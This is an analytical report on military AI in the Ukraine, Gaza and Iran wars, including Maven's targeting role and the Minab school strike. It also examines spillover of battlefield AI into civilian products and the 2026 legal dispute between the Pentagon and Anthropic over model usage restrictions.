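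In March 2025, the Guardian reported a clearer case of new development, in which Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Commercial transcription and translation models generally worked best in English, so they were poorly suited to an army listening to Palestinian phone calls.

Israel, like Ukraine, came to face a shortage of soldiers. Its defence ministry set up a hub for AI and autonomy research, and officials hoped that autonomous weapons would help in wars that need many soldiers (Greenberg, *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research*, 2025). In September 2026 the military said it would create a branch for AI and autonomous warfare to oversee robotic systems in the air, on land and at sea (Swan, *Robotics wars*, 2026). Hamas and Hezbollah have nothing like Russia's jammers, so the shortage of soldiers seems enough by itself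 to create a demand for autonomy.

### Maven in the Iran war

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main decision-support system. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and in the first 24 hours Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. That was ten times what had been possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

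Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models draw a box around a possible target. An operator can select the target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. The same work used to take eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said staff once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

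In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war. The reduction in staff is probably smaller in a real war, with a real enemy and real civilians, but even a team of 200 would be a tenfold reduction.

The long wars against insurgents did much more than the war with Iran to steer the development of AI that helps find targets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, after its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in. Airwars notes that, well before the Iran war, an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had publicly credited Maven with helping to find targets for strikes in Iraq.

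The Iran war may have helped to secure Maven's funding, but it can hardly have been the main reason. On 9 March, nine days after the first strikes, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg announced in a memo that Maven would become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. He justified the change by citing a plan, which the Pentagon has pursued since 2019, to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

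Language models came to Maven late. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks, and Claude powered Maven's language functions when the Iran war began. (The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over its terms of use.) Accounts of what Claude did in the war vary a good deal:

- It quickly scanned and summarised documents, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
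- It let commanders generate target lists and rank them by importance, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
- It suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

The last figure is so close to the total number of targets struck that it may cover all of Maven's output, not just Claude's. The government has also said in a lawsuit that it used xAI's model Grok to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, 2026). It said this while defending Elon Musk's data centre, so it had a reason to stress Grok's military value. Claude and Grok were both general-purpose models that their developers had built mainly for civilian customers.

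Maven's speed soon became less useful. By the White House's count, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, or about 320 a day after the first day. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven had largely removed the bottleneck the Pentagon built it to remove, but it could not identify which strikes would end the war.

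### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare gives a total of more than 170. The school had once been part of a military base. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the strike.

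In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame. The base was a fixed target, probably on a list the United States had built up over decades. Analysts failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and missed public information about the school. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but their outdated information gave them little reason to doubt it. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since even Iranian business listings mentioned the school.

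Later reports attributed a larger role to software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An unreleased Pentagon review listed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Maven as causes, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

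These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them. The note was missed partly because military systems did not share their data. If Maven drew on the outdated record, it could have recommended the school without any fault in its code, and a person could then have approved the strike. With 1,000 targets to hit in a day and fewer staff working on civilian harm, the military was also less likely to catch the mistake. Lawfare similarly argues that AI lets bad data do damage at much greater speed and scale.

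Better image recognition would probably not have helped, because a model that recognised every building perfectly could still have matched this building to an old record of a military base. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. The models have probably improved since then.

Minab also illustrates what armies neglect to order. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Some of the technology already existed. Albergotti describes software that can compare satellite images for changes, but reviewers would normally have used it only if they had noticed something odd. Running it on every old target, or warning users that a record was years out of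 date, looks much easier than building Maven, but the Pentagon had put its money and attention into finding and striking more targets.

### Armies that watched Ukraine

Armies not at war could copy what worked in Ukraine. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Hicks presented it as a way to counter China's advantage in numbers, so the Pentagon was preparing for a very different war from the one in which cheap drones had proved effective.

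The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme borrows more of Ukraine's method. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that the programme would spend about $1 billion over four rounds, and that soldiers would fly the competing drones before each round of orders.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 12 | 5 |
| Drones | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Price per drone | $5,000 | $2,300 |

These are the plan's figures, and actual orders may differ. Like the Union's fixed price for artificial legs, the falling price should push suppliers to cut costs, which makes it hard to include AI that needs an expensive chip or camera. The trials are also a weaker test than the Ukrainian front, because the drones don't face an enemy who redesigns its jammers every two or three months to defeat them.

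In the Iran war, Gulf states faced the same cheap Shahed drones as Ukraine. Ukraine first sent specialists to the region, and in July 2026 it approved a procedure that lets partner countries buy directly from Ukrainian manufacturers (Rozouvan, *Ukraine approves mechanism for partner countries to procure Ukrainian weapons*, 2026). At least 27 countries, 12 of them outside NATO, had joined the underlying scheme, the Drone Deal. Each contract must be worth at least $335,000, and Ukraine's defence ministry will hold back products it considers critical.

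A Gulf state could join a scheme without placing an order, and it could meet much of its need with remotely piloted interceptors. Large orders would still matter to Ukrainian firms, because foreign buyers may want things that Ukraine's army does not, such as drones that cope with extreme heat. Israeli firms may see similar effects. Malca says European buyers now want Israeli systems with a combat record.

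### Do smaller wars feed an arms race?

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that wars without great powers fighting on both sides, including those in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, speed up the development and spread of military AI. Rivals then feel pressure to match what they have seen. The researchers consider the faster development and spread close to certain. They think it is plausible but uncertain that such copying makes war between great powers more likely, and that the effect may be modest.

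In simplified form, their model of this risk is

P(great-power war) = E × C × W

where C is the rate of crises between great powers, W is the share of crises that lead to war, and E is how much smaller wars multiply the risk. If E is 1, they have no effect. Suppose there is one crisis a decade and one crisis in 50 leads to war, so that the risk is 0.2% a year. If smaller wars raised E to 1.2, the risk would be 0.24%. These numbers are invented. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate E, and judge only that the testing of AI weapons in smaller wars is somewhat likely to raise it.

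Military capabilities spread among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which exchange battlefield lessons and develop some systems together. By one estimate, four fifths of the key electronics in Russia's drones come from China. Under an agreement with Russia, North Korea will provide as many as 12,000 workers for a factory site that builds Shahed-type drones. Russia's use of Iranian designs in Ukraine also produces lessons for weapons that Iran later gives to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

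This is good evidence that drones, components and manufacturing skills are spreading, but weaker evidence about AI. Importing chips does not teach a country to train a guidance model, and a worker who assembles Shaheds may learn nothing about software. Kempkey and colleagues make a similar point about terrorism, where they find that, so far, human skill has spread but AI knowledge has not. Their evidence also shows more about what China sells than about what it has learned. Chinese suppliers can see which parts Russia and Ukraine are buying, but we would need evidence from China's own orders to show that the war has changed what its army wants.

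The claim about faster development fits Ukraine well, because few civilian customers need interceptors or terminal guidance for cheap attack drones. It fits Gaza and Iran less well, because armies there mostly made heavier use of systems they already had. Even in Ukraine, some of the hardware is civilian. Kempkey and colleagues mention that Russia's Lancet drones use Nvidia modules to recognise targets.

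Replicator brought a lesson from a smaller war into the competition between great powers. But such a war does not necessarily make a bigger one more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, and a state that trusts its defences has less reason to strike first. Arms races do not reliably lead to war either, though they are more dangerous between existing rivals such as the United States and China.

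Kempkey and colleagues also cite Paul Scharre's argument that "arms race" is the wrong term, because AI is a general-purpose technology and military spending on it has not grown abnormally fast. Scharre wrote that in 2021, before the full-scale war in Ukraine, so his claim about spending needs rechecking. AI is still a general-purpose technology, which makes the effect of any one war hard to measure. Civilian AI improved enormously over the same years, and armies would have bought some of it anyway, as Kempkey and colleagues partly concede. Purchases that make little sense without Ukraine's experience, such as large stocks of interceptor drones, are therefore better evidence that armies learned from the war than a general rise in AI spending is.

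### Different shortages, different products

An army's shortages are a fairly good guide to the AI it wanted, but they don't reliably show whether the product exists because of the war.

| War or buyer's concern | Scarce resource | Capability demanded | Buyer | Evidence that demand changed what was built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Reliable radio links, soldiers and affordable air defence | Guidance that survives jamming, interceptors and video analysis | Defence ministry and individual units | Strong for interceptors and guidance, though much of the underlying AI is civilian |
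| Gaza | Analysts' time, and later soldiers | Target suggestions, translation and search | Israeli military, which also develops its own systems | Mixed: Gospel is older than the war, but Unit 8200 trained a new Arabic model |
| Iran, American side | Staff to turn intelligence into strikes | One system for finding targets and assigning weapons | Pentagon, mainly through Palantir | Weak for this war, stronger for the earlier wars in Iraq and Afghanistan |
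| Iran, Gulf states | Affordable air defence | Help against Shahed drones | Gulf governments | Requests for Ukrainian specialists, which do not show new development |
| Possible war with China | Large numbers of cheap weapons | Mass-produced drones with some autonomy | Pentagon | Plans and prices, with no combat results |

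## Do battlefield capabilities reach civilian products?

There is little evidence so far that AI built for the war in Ukraine has reached civilian products, although officials, investors and companies often predict that it will. The evidence that civilian technology moves into weapons is much clearer.

### What counts as spillover

Many civilian products look like military ones, but this doesn't show that their capabilities came from the battlefield, because universities and AI companies have their own reasons to work on the same problems. In October 2026 Aniket Bera, a computer scientist at Purdue University, posted a video of a small drone following a person through a forest without satellite navigation or maps, according to TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest without GPS* (2026). *Robostral Navigate*, by the French company Mistral AI, describes the company's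 model for steering a robot using one ordinary camera. Ukrainian drones do similar things when jamming cuts their links.

Under a better standard, a civilian product counts as spillover only if someone can trace its code, data, people or components to military work. Satellite navigation on a phone clearly meets this standard because it uses signals from satellites that the US military built. The Purdue drone would meet it if, for example, its tracking code came from an army project. The standard will miss some real spillover because secrecy hides many links and engineers can carry ideas to a new job without leaving a record. A lack of traced cases is therefore only weak evidence that spillover is rare.

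Figures for "dual-use" output are even less informative, because they count goods that civilians could use, whether or not civilians buy them. Kyiv School of Economics' *Ukraine's Dual-Use Sector* (2026) values Ukraine's dual-use production in 2024 at €5.5 billion, from more than 3,400 companies. About €3 billion of that also counts as defence output. Drones account for €2.7 billion, about half of the total, up from €27 million in 2020, and the army surely bought most of them. Most of the rest is components and machinery that arms factories also need, such as communication equipment and metal-processing machines.

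### People, software and components

Engineers take their experience with them when they change projects. Between 2011 and 2015, the British Army used about 20 converted Land Rovers in Afghanistan that could drive themselves and look for buried bombs with ground-penetrating radar and cameras. After the withdrawal, the army decided it no longer needed them. Andrew Maloney, chief engineer at IDV Robotics, says in Uncrewed Systems Technology's *IDV Robotics Viking UGV* that the team had gained a lot of practical knowledge and was looking for ways to apply it. That shows the team kept its knowledge after the army lost interest, but not that the knowledge reached a civilian product. In Ukraine, technology workers have mostly moved from civilian jobs to defence since 2022. Many may go back after the war, and their return could become the most important way for battlefield capabilities to reach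 civilian products, and the hardest to document.

Claims about software are harder to check. CEPA writes that Ukrainian AI modules for threat detection and electronic warfare are moving into cybersecurity, supply-chain monitoring and "smart cities". It also says battlefield lessons have helped develop drones for farming, infrastructure inspection and disaster response. Both claims are plausible, but to meet the standard, someone would have to name a civilian product and show which military code it uses.

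The best-documented case of trained models and data carrying over to civilian products is still the Chinese facial-recognition firms that made more commercial software after gaining access to police video. No comparable study exists for battlefield data. Some parts of a drone's software should transfer better than others. A program that keeps any chosen object in view could follow a cyclist or livestock, but a model that recognises Russian artillery has little civilian use.

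Large military orders might also make components cheaper for everyone. Ukraine's output of navigation and sensor instruments had grown by 62%, to €214 million, by 2024. But higher output doesn't necessarily lower civilian prices, and wartime demand can raise them, as it has at times for drone parts. Ukraine's orders probably make little difference to the price of ordinary cameras and chips, because the consumer electronics market is so much larger. An effect would be easier to find in specialised parts, such as the low-power chips that Britain and Ukraine plan to explore together. These could become a traceable case if the project produces a chip and a civilian manufacturer uses it.

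### Britain's claims about air traffic control and trains

When Britain signed its AI agreement with Ukraine, the UK government said the deal could "revolutionise all parts of public life", from air traffic control to train systems, but would focus first on defence and national security. The evidence for air traffic control is quite different from the evidence for train systems.

Britain already has a project to develop AI for air traffic control, called Project Bluebird. As *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) explains, it is a partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its AI agents practise in a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe the data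 behind it, which cover more than 20 million flights since 2016:

- surveillance data, mostly from radar, with each aircraft's position, height and speed about every six seconds
- flight plans and the instructions that controllers gave
- weather forecasts and reconstructions of past weather

An agent that directs airliners has to decide which aircraft should climb, descend, turn or change speed, and when. Labelled pictures of tanks and Shahed drones contain almost nothing that would help with this, though they might help an airport spot a drone near a runway.

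Battlefield data would also do little to solve the problems that the civilian researchers have met. Bluebird's agents failed their first attempt at a series of radar exams designed for trainee controllers, according to CANSO, the air navigation industry's association. The developers planned to make the code run more smoothly in real time. NATS already uses one tool from the project, a version of the digital twin with clearly civilian origins, to help recruit controllers.

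The claim about trains is better supported, because one of the agreement's first pilot projects uses distributed acoustic sensing, which railways can use. The technology turns a fibre-optic cable into a row of vibration sensors, more than 150 per kilometre according to Railway-News. Software then identifies whether a vibration came from a train, a falling rock or someone digging.

Railways had this technology years before the agreement, however. In 2019 the railway sensor maker Sensonic partnered with Sintela, one of the British start-ups in the pilots, and in 2020 the two formed a joint venture. Sensonic says that one of its rockfall alerts prevented a train accident in 2022, and that it has over 800 terabytes of railway data. It also announced a trial with Chicago's transit authority to detect intruders and fallen objects on the tracks, according to Railways Africa's *Sensonic and Chicago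 Transit Test Latest Rail Safety and Security Innovation*. Sintela thus serves both markets, but its railway business came before its work with Ukrainian data.

Ukrainian recordings of vehicles and footsteps near the front might still help the software recognise intruders, though drone images could not train a vibration model directly. A good test would compare missed intruders and false alarms on the same stretch of railway for versions of the software trained with and without the Ukrainian data. Until someone publishes such a result, the government's claim about trains is plausible but unproven. Its claim about air traffic control has almost no support.

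### Mines, robots and private air defence

Mine clearance is probably the most promising route to civilian use, because the military and civilian tasks are so similar. KSE Institute expects demining to support long-term demand for ground robots, so that their makers depend less on wartime orders. But an army that must open a route under fire may accept a few missed mines to save time, while a farmer needs nearly all of them gone. Detection software that was good enough for the army could therefore need a lot more work before farmers could safely rely on it.

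CEPA also suggests uses for Ukrainian ground robots in mining, warehouses and the handling of hazardous materials, and names the makers VATAG and Lanka Robotics. A sale to a mine would count as spillover under the standard above, but it might involve very little AI. Fewer than 1% of the ground robots in combat were truly autonomous in early 2026, so most makers could offer a mine only a tough, remote-controlled vehicle.

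Private companies in Ukraine are already using interceptor drones. By June 2026, 30 companies had permission to form their own air-defence groups, and these groups had brought down more than 20 Russian drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Expands Private Air Defense to Manned Aircraft and Warhead-Equipped Interceptor Drones*. Nova Poshta, the country's largest express-delivery company, is taking part. In November the government allowed companies to protect other firms' sites under contract and to put warheads on their interceptors.

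These drones are clearly military in origin, but the groups work under military command against Russian attack drones, so the scheme is closer to a privately staffed part of the army's air defence than to a civilian market. It could still give Ukrainian firms experience selling to the operators of warehouses and power plants. In peacetime an airport is more likely to face a stray hobby drone, and an exploding interceptor could be more dangerous to passengers than the drone. Airports would probably get more use out of the radar, microphones and software that detect drones than out of the interceptors.

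### Civilian technology came first

NASA needed navigation without satellites long before the war, because there is no GPS on Mars. Its rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, used visual odometry to measure how far they had slipped on soft or steep ground (Volpe, *MER Surface Navigation*). In the first 18 months, the rovers drove about 30% of their distance autonomously. *NASA Developing AI to Steer Using Landmarks* (Hille, 2022) describes a NASA engineer training AI to navigate the Moon by features on the horizon.

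Claims that civilian technology reached the battlefield need the same standard of proof as claims of the reverse. Mars rovers were navigating by camera long before Ukrainian drones did, but that similarity does not show that any of the drones' code came from NASA. Ukrainian developers had to make the general method work on a cheap drone that flies fast over a front line.

Other cases do meet the standard, because the weapon contains the civilian component or code. Ukrainian units still rely heavily on camera drones from the Chinese companies DJI and Autel, although KSE Institute considers them a security risk. Russia's Lancets use Nvidia modules, and many Ukrainian guidance developers started from open-source vision software. Hobbyists began work on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, in the 2000s, and Ukraine used it in the drones that attacked Russian airbases in June 2025.

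The supply of civilian technology also affected which weapons developed fastest. The army urgently needed both aerial drones and ground robots, but it got aerial drones first. KSE Institute says that aerial drones developed faster partly because their makers could get ready-made components, software and training courses. Demand for aerial drones was also higher, and their results were easier to predict.

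Improvements made for the war could eventually return to civilian use. Jamming and false signals also affect airliners near war zones, so airlines have a reason to want backup navigation. If an airline bought a system that a Ukrainian company had improved for drones, only the improvement would be military spillover, because the basic method was civilian to begin with.

### Why so little may get through

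Secrecy limits the spread of military AI and makes it harder to trace. Companies never handle the Ukrainian ministry's footage directly, and the Brave1 Dataroom admits only defence companies that pass security checks, according to eWeek's *Ukraine and Palantir Build Secure AI Lab for Air Defense*. A start-up that wanted to inspect power lines could not simply ask for the images. Depending on its licence, a defence company might be able to use a model it trained there in a civilian product.

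The data are also a poor match for most civilian tasks. A model for inspecting power lines needs training images of cracked insulators, which a dataset of armoured vehicles doesn't contain. Developers could keep the parts of a military model that detect edges and shapes in low-quality images and retrain the rest. But they could also start from a public vision model, which has usually been trained on a far wider range of ordinary objects, so the military model would have to be noticeably better to be worth the legal trouble.

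Export rules and limited finance hold back the companies. The German Marshall Fund (2026) lists Ukraine's export controls as an obstacle to industrial cooperation with the European Union, and calls for funding to help Ukrainian firms with certification and security clearance. It is mainly concerned with military sales, but a guidance module sold to a farmer may also need an export licence.

Many international development lenders also refuse companies that earn more than 10% of their revenue from military customers, according to the Kyiv School of Economics. A company with €9 million in military sales would need €81 million in civilian sales to qualify. The rule therefore excludes most drone makers that want to borrow to enter a civilian market.

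Safety certification may be the biggest barrier for products that could kill someone if they failed. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

3 / n

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Ukraine's guidance test in September 2026 gave the seven firms at most 21 attempts in total, and a firm could miss once and still pass. That was sensible for choosing attack drones, but an aviation regulator could learn very little from the results.

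Simulation can make thousands of trials practical. Bluebird's digital twin runs up to 200 times faster than real time. But Pepper and colleagues argue that trained controllers must also assess air traffic control agents, because automated tests miss controllers' situational judgements. Each new version of the software may need at least some of this evaluation again, so a company used to sending soldiers an update every few weeks would have to work very differently.

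### Police and criminal groups

These barriers are weaker for some harmful uses. A police force may be able to buy surveillance software without the safety case that air traffic control needs, and criminals ignore export controls.

The British cable project, which is meant to guard against protesters as well as spies, is the clearest recent example of a possible move into policing. The government has suggested prisons, railways and energy plants as later sites. A buried cable can detect footsteps, but not whether they belong to a spy, a protester or someone walking a dog. Whether it becomes a policing tool depends on what the site's owner does with the alerts and whether the owner records everyone who passes.

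It is much less clear that this surveillance comes from the battlefield. By 2023, Sensonic had already shown that it could detect people walking and digging near railways. The Ukrainian data may make the system more accurate, or mainly make it easier to present as proven in war. The civil-liberties concern is the same in either case, but only greater accuracy would be spillover from the battlefield.

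The documented spread to criminal groups is mostly of drones and flying skills. Mexican drug cartels were already dropping explosives from commercial drones before 2022, so they did not need the war in Ukraine to give them the idea. In 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Ukrainian counter-intelligence was investigating foreign volunteers suspected of joining up to learn FPV flying for Latin American cartels. The suspicion is unproven, but it fits what Kempkey and colleagues found for terrorism, where human skill had spread but knowledge of AI had not.

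Terminal guidance could change that, because it replaces some of the pilot's skill. Ukrainian soldiers learned to use it in a day at most, and a criminal with a stolen module might not need much longer. Modules can also be copied or resold, which makes them harder to track than trained pilots, so Ukraine and its allies have reason to plan for what happens to their stocks when the war ends.

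## How far do military buyers steer frontier AI laboratories?

Frontier laboratories depend much less on armies than drone makers do, so military orders should have less influence on what they invent. A military buyer could still change what a model can do, what its users may do with it, or which company supplies it. The Pentagon has clearly affected permitted uses and the choice of supplier, but its effect on capabilities is much harder to find.

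### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. In it, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", and so assumes that civilian companies are in the lead. The strategy sets up seven projects, each with one accountable leader. Each project's intended users must give a first demonstration within six months.

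| Project | Stated aim | Mainly new or existing capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI | New |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to plan campaigns and manage battles, including strikes | New software, probably on existing models |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations of combat with AI | New |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" | New |
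| Project Grant | AI helps to deter opponents through "dynamic pressure" | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get access to leading AI models | Existing |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over office work | New software, probably on existing models |

The last column is a judgement based on the projects' stated aims, because the memo does not sort them this way or give any of them a budget. None of the seven calls for a laboratory to train a new general-purpose model, although a classified annex covers other work. Most of the new development would be software that connects existing models to military data and tasks. Laboratories could build some of that software, but so could Palantir or a small contractor.

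A companion memo gives companies two ways to deal with the Pentagon, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. One office will present companies with the military's main operational problems, and the Defense Innovation Unit will help the armed services adopt existing products. Stating problems could draw inventors to work on them, as it did in World War II, but buying existing products mostly rewards companies for what they had already decided to make.

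GenAI.mil is the clearest case of the military buying AI that already exists. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). That is more than half of the staff it is meant to serve, and a very large number for a software company to reach through one customer.

The strategy also requires officials to get the newest models to the troops within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". That is very fast for a department whose major programmes take 12 years. But because the 30 days start at public release, the laboratory's civilian schedule determines when the military gets a new model. The rule gives companies a reason to prepare a secure military version early, but it does not specify what the next model should be able to do.

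Hegseth said in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting a model to reliably do what people intend.

The orders on data could have more effect on capabilities. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office can now order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses has seven days to justify the refusal. The Chinese facial-recognition firms that got more police data went on to make more commercial software. However, the memo does not guarantee that laboratories can train on military data, and a model that only looks up a maintenance record for a mechanic learns nothing lasting from it.

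Hegseth also wants no models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and he ordered officials to write benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. Laboratories tend to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so these benchmarks could affect training directly. If a laboratory gave military and civilian users the same model, the effect would reach civilians too.

Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This term lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's own policy prohibits, but it does not change the model itself.

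### How much the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon announced agreements with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. Actual payments can be much lower than the ceiling.

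If the Pentagon had spent the agreement's full $200 million evenly, Anthropic would have received $25 million a quarter. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported in November 2026 that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. The agreement would have supplied about 0.15% of that.

When Anthropic signed the agreement, its quarterly revenue was about $1.4 billion, so $25 million would have been 1.8% of it. Civilian sales then grew so fast that the contract's share of revenue fell by more than nine tenths in a year. If invention responded to revenue as it did among the Civil War limb makers, the contract's effect would be too small to detect.

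Direct contracts are only part of a laboratory's military business, though. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has reached the Pentagon largely through other companies' platforms, and defence contractors also use it in their own work. The comparison also covers only one laboratory, and a company with smaller civilian sales would have more reason to care about $200 million.

### Why a small customer can have influence

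Unlike an ordinary customer, the American government can bar a supplier from its contracts and from other companies' work on those contracts. It can also invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private production for national defence. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both measures.

Such measures can put far more money at risk than the original contract was worth. Anthropic told the court that the full set of sanctions against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its agreement. Anthropic had reason to stress the damage, but the estimate is plausible because the sanctions would have stopped every military contractor from doing any business with it.

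The military also controls access to classified networks. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. A laboratory that loses this access also loses users and their feedback, and may need years to return. Laboratories seem to value government access for more than the revenue. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the American government for $1, much as Palantir gave its software to Ukraine.

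A dispute with the Pentagon can also hurt a laboratory's reputation. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts after the government called it a security risk, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, just after the sanctions, which shows that a public fight with the Pentagon need not ruin a laboratory with plenty of civilian customers. However, a court suspended most of the sanctions within a month, so this growth does not show that they were harmless.

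Military buyers also depend on the laboratories. When President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Iran war began the day after the order, while Claude was still running Maven's language functions.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for the public. By January 2026 it allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

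In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he wrote that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms from December until early March.

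Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. The court later noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

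Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk label and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

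### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law | Section 3252, from the defence code | Section 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
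| Conduct covered | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Also before the court | Trump's order, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against nearly all of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 did not apply to an American company that openly stated its terms, and that it did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded presidential authority and the claims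 against agencies that had taken no final action.

Much of the evidence concerned what Anthropic could do after delivering a model to the Pentagon. The company cannot reach, change or switch off the model, or see what users type. The model's behaviour stays fixed until someone installs a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test first. The government did not rebut this, but argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. If so, Hegseth's rule on installing new models within 30 days would add to the risk, because each new version is another opportunity to tamper.

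The Washington judges had already shown more deference. According to Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in a war.

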